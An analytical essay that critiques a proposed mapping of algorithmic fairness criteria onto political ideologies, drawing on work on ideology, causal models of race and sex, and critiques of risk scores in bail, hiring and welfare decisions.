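They extend Nilforoshan and colleagues' result on path-specific fairness, and prove that several popular criteria almost always lead a college to admit a class that is both less prepared and less diverse than it could have been. Anyone who values preparation and diversity, in whatever proportions, would prefer a policy that ignores the criterion.

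The college with the faulty test could admit more qualified students and more members of group 2 by adding ten points to group 2's scores. A liberal who mostly wants diversity and a conservative who mostly wants qualified students should both choose this adjustment if they care only about results. It is hard to see how the blind rule could express the values of either.

Many people care about more than results, though. Someone who objects in principle to any use of race will keep the blind rule even if dropping it would improve results for everybody, and such a principle can belong to an ideology. But a consequentialist who distrusts officials might support the same rule, and you would have to ask both why they favor it to learn how they differ.

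Whether a fairness definition expresses an ideology also depends on the setting. Corbett-Davies and colleagues contrast college admissions, where one applicant's place is another's rejection, with screening for diabetes. A clinic can screen as many people as it likes, and a healthy patient gains nothing from giving up a morning for a blood test, so doctors and patients largely want the same thing. The American Diabetes Association advises doctors to start screening Asian Americans at a lower weight for their height than other adults, because they tend to develop the disease at lower weights. This policy openly uses race and doesn't aim at equal screening rates. Some people object to any use of race in medicine, but you can't infer much about a doctor's views on affirmative action from the fact that she follows this advice.

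The same person may also want different criteria for different decisions. She might want equal false alarm rates in bail, where a false alarm puts a harmless person in jail. She might prefer calibrated scores in lending, since a bank can charge riskier borrowers more instead of refusing them. In admissions, she might want roughly equal selection rates because she values a mixed class. These preferences don't contradict each other, and changing criteria this way would be fairly normal, since most of the Americans in Sasaki and colleagues' survey did so between scenarios.

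A defender of the mapping could answer that ideologies often apply the same principle differently in different settings. A libertarian, for example, might demand strict protection against false alarms from the state but let private banks lend as they please. That is a reasonable description of ideologies, but Lam would then need a separate table for each kind of decision. He offers a single table for credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and research.

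### Ideologies as clusters of ideas

In his influential *Ideologies and Political Theory* (1996), the political theorist Michael Freeden described ideologies as arrangements of concepts, some central and some marginal, that give each other their meaning. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all talk about liberty, for example, but they differ in how central they make it and in which concepts surround it, such as individual rights, inherited institutions or common ownership. Each ideology also treats one meaning of a disputed word as settled, which Freeden called "decontestation".

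The W in D ⊥ A | W is a disputed term of this kind. One person reads it as exam results, another as effort and a third as need, which is how the socialist housing officer ended up with the formula assigned to the right. The formula leaves out most of what Freeden thought distinguished one ideology from another, so it is weak evidence of a person's politics.

Many citizens don't have such an arrangement of ideas. In a 1964 essay, the political scientist Philip Converse examined what Americans had said in interviews about the parties and candidates of 1956. Only about 2.5 percent relied on an abstract scale such as liberal and conservative, and another 9 percent used such ideas loosely. Forty-two percent talked about which groups a party would help or hurt.

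Converse also measured how well a person's position on one domestic issue predicted their position on another. The average correlation was 0.53 among candidates for Congress but only 0.23 among the public. On those figures, a voter's support for a blind admissions rule would be a poor guide to the voter's other opinions.

Those interviews are seventy years old, and American voters have since sorted themselves much more neatly into parties. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder found in 2008 that voters' opinions look much more stable when researchers average answers to many questions, so some of the disorder Converse saw was probably measurement error. Lam can add that he is writing for policymakers, who resemble the candidates more than the voters.

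Among politicians, supporting a rule can also signal party affiliation. When an American official praises a "colorblind society" today, most listeners can tell which party he belongs to. This is probably the best sense in which unawareness expresses an ideology, but it depends on the date, since the NAACP's lawyers used the same language in the 1950s.

### Whether race can be a cause

Lam's diagrams all show group membership as a single variable with arrows leading out of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that anyone who draws such a diagram has misunderstood what race and sex are.

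Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, which accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female ones. Judea Pearl's diagram of the case has one arrow from sex to admission and another route from sex through choice of department. As equations, this is

department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department)

To isolate the direct effect, an analyst imagines that everyone applies to the same department, such as math, and then changes only the applicants' sex. This works only if the two equations describe separate mechanisms, so that changing one does not change the other. This assumption is called modularity.

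Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think modularity fails here. The diagram requires a trait, "sex-on-its-own", that exists before its social consequences and would keep its meaning if they changed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what being a woman is, as a social status. On this view, a society that steers women toward some subjects and away from others is partly defining that status.

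A goalkeeper's right to handle the ball is a simpler case. Having that right is part of what makes someone a goalkeeper, so being a goalkeeper doesn't cause a player to have it. You could not take the right away and measure the effect of goalkeeping alone.

An employer who rejected everyone with attached earlobes would be foolish and unkind, but most people would not consider this the same kind of wrong as sex discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann attribute the difference to the social meaning of being a woman or a man. They would therefore replace causal diagrams with diagrams of what makes up a group, and then argue about which ways of acting on someone's membership in that group are wrong.

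Kohler-Hausmann had earlier made a similar objection to audit studies such as the résumé experiment. As Phenomenal World (2019) summarizes it, if race consists of practices, institutions and expectations, it makes no sense to say that race alone "directly caused" a decision. A follow-up essay in Phenomenal World (2019) extends the criticism to path-specific fairness, because the analyst still starts by switching race from Black to white at the top of the diagram.

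*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) reviews several replies from causal modelers. Some say the real cause is the employer's perception of race, or a signal of race such as a name. Others treat race as a bundle of elements and say discrimination occurs if any element causes worse treatment. These replies let audit studies continue, but Mossé and colleagues do not think they fully solve the problem, partly because the replies attribute the treatment to something associated with race instead of to race itself.

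Their own solution is to describe the situation at two levels. They imagine a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can say it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red. Changing whether the object is red also changes its shade, but redness can still be a cause. The two descriptions agree because changing crimson to cyan in the detailed one has the same effect as changing red to blue in the simple one.

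They argue that race, like the color red, summarizes many lower-level features, and that it causes worse treatment if changing those features changes the treatment. Modularity fails between race and those features, as one should expect when one thing summarizes the others.

The analyst still has to say which features make up race. Suppose an employer treats Emily and Lakisha alike but marks down graduates of Howard University, which is historically Black. The employer has directly discriminated by race if attending Howard is part of what makes up race, but not if race consists only of names and appearance. Mossé and colleagues want people to state such assumptions openly, so that others can challenge them with evidence or moral argument.

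This seems better than abandoning causal models, because it preserves the résumé experiment's findings and shows where the disagreement lies. But it means accepting Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's important point that drawing the diagram can't settle what belongs to the group.

American courts still use the causal picture. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court told judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." Under that test, an employer discriminates by sex if it fires a man for being attracted to men but would have kept a woman who was. Justice Neil Gorsuch, a Trump appointee, wrote the opinion, and all four liberal justices joined it.

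The mapping can't represent Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's position because Lam's signs depend on separating group membership (A) from merit (W) and data (X). If some of what Lam puts in W or X is really part of A, the division between direct and indirect influence is no longer fixed. A college that ignores race but marks applicants down for attending a historically Black high school would be unaware on one account of race and openly discriminatory on another. The table of effects then no longer works, but the formula D ⊥ A is less affected because anyone can count admissions once applicants have been sorted into groups.

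The view also isn't clearly left or right. Most readers would probably place it on the left, and it challenges color blindness more deeply than a preference that offsets biased grades does. But it doesn't imply that a lottery, or any other rule, should be used. A traditional conservative might agree that being a woman consists partly of certain social roles, and want to preserve them.

### Fair algorithms and fair institutions

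By 2026 Narayanan had come to doubt that an algorithm by itself can be called fair or unfair. He argues that the question is a category error, because an algorithm's statistical properties have little to do with what happens to people. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, a gap that testing the score could not have revealed. It arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. Within a county, the two groups saw similar gains.

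Narayanan also points out that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not yet committed. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to measure the harm of such detention by asking people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. They concluded that no existing tool can identify defendants that dangerous. All four of Lam's criteria are about which defendants to detain, so the table can't show that a libertarian and a progressive agree when both oppose jailing people for predicted crimes.

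A fairness definition also leaves out whether the system works. Journalists found that Retorio, a tool that scores job applicants on video, gave the same video much higher marks after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. If bookshelves have nothing to do with an applicant's group or merit, a tool that selected people by their bookshelves would satisfy D ⊥ (A, W), the criterion Lam assigns to the far left, even if a call center had bought it to save money.

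Narayanan adds that employers use such tools mostly to fill low-paid jobs, and rarely to hire the engineers and psychologists who build the tools. No metric for a single system can reveal that difference, because it appears only when you compare jobs.

People also need a way to challenge mistakes. Dutch authorities used an automated system to help identify welfare fraud and wrongly accused thousands of families, many of whom struggled to appeal. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. Officials had discriminated by treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk, but accusing every nationality at the same rate would not have helped a falsely accused parent, who needed somebody to reopen her file.

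Lam could fairly answer that his subject is discrimination and that a theory of one problem needn't solve others. Narayanan accepts that unequal error rates can be a useful warning, and he credits the fairness movement with some successes. Amazon, for instance, scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women. The omissions matter mainly if a legislator takes the table as a guide to what her party should think about a bail tool or a hiring tool as a whole.

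Narayanan and Lam disagree more deeply about the role of politics. Narayanan thinks that disputes over disparities belong to democratic politics, by which he means public debate as well as elections. He argues that scholars can invent a fairness definition to support almost any answer. Lam also wants to return the choice to politics, but he expects policymakers to state their beliefs about bias first and then derive the matching rule from them.

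Narayanan doubts that people can do this. He relies on a 1959 essay, *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, in which Charles Lindblom argued that administrators cannot rank their values in the abstract and discover them only by choosing between particular policies. A legislator may not know how much she cares about a racial gap in lending until she learns that closing it would mean two more defaults in every hundred loans, or ten. If Lindblom was right, she would settle on a formula only after making such choices, and might not need one.

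Leaving everything to public debate is also dangerous, because discrimination law exists partly to protect minorities from what a majority might decide. But a legislature can protect people without relying on a fairness formula, as Idaho did in 2019 after dropping the proposal for equal error rates. Its law opens the data behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection and entitles defendants to see how a tool calculated their scores. A legislator could vote for both provisions whether she thought the data were biased against a group, biased in its favor or accurate.
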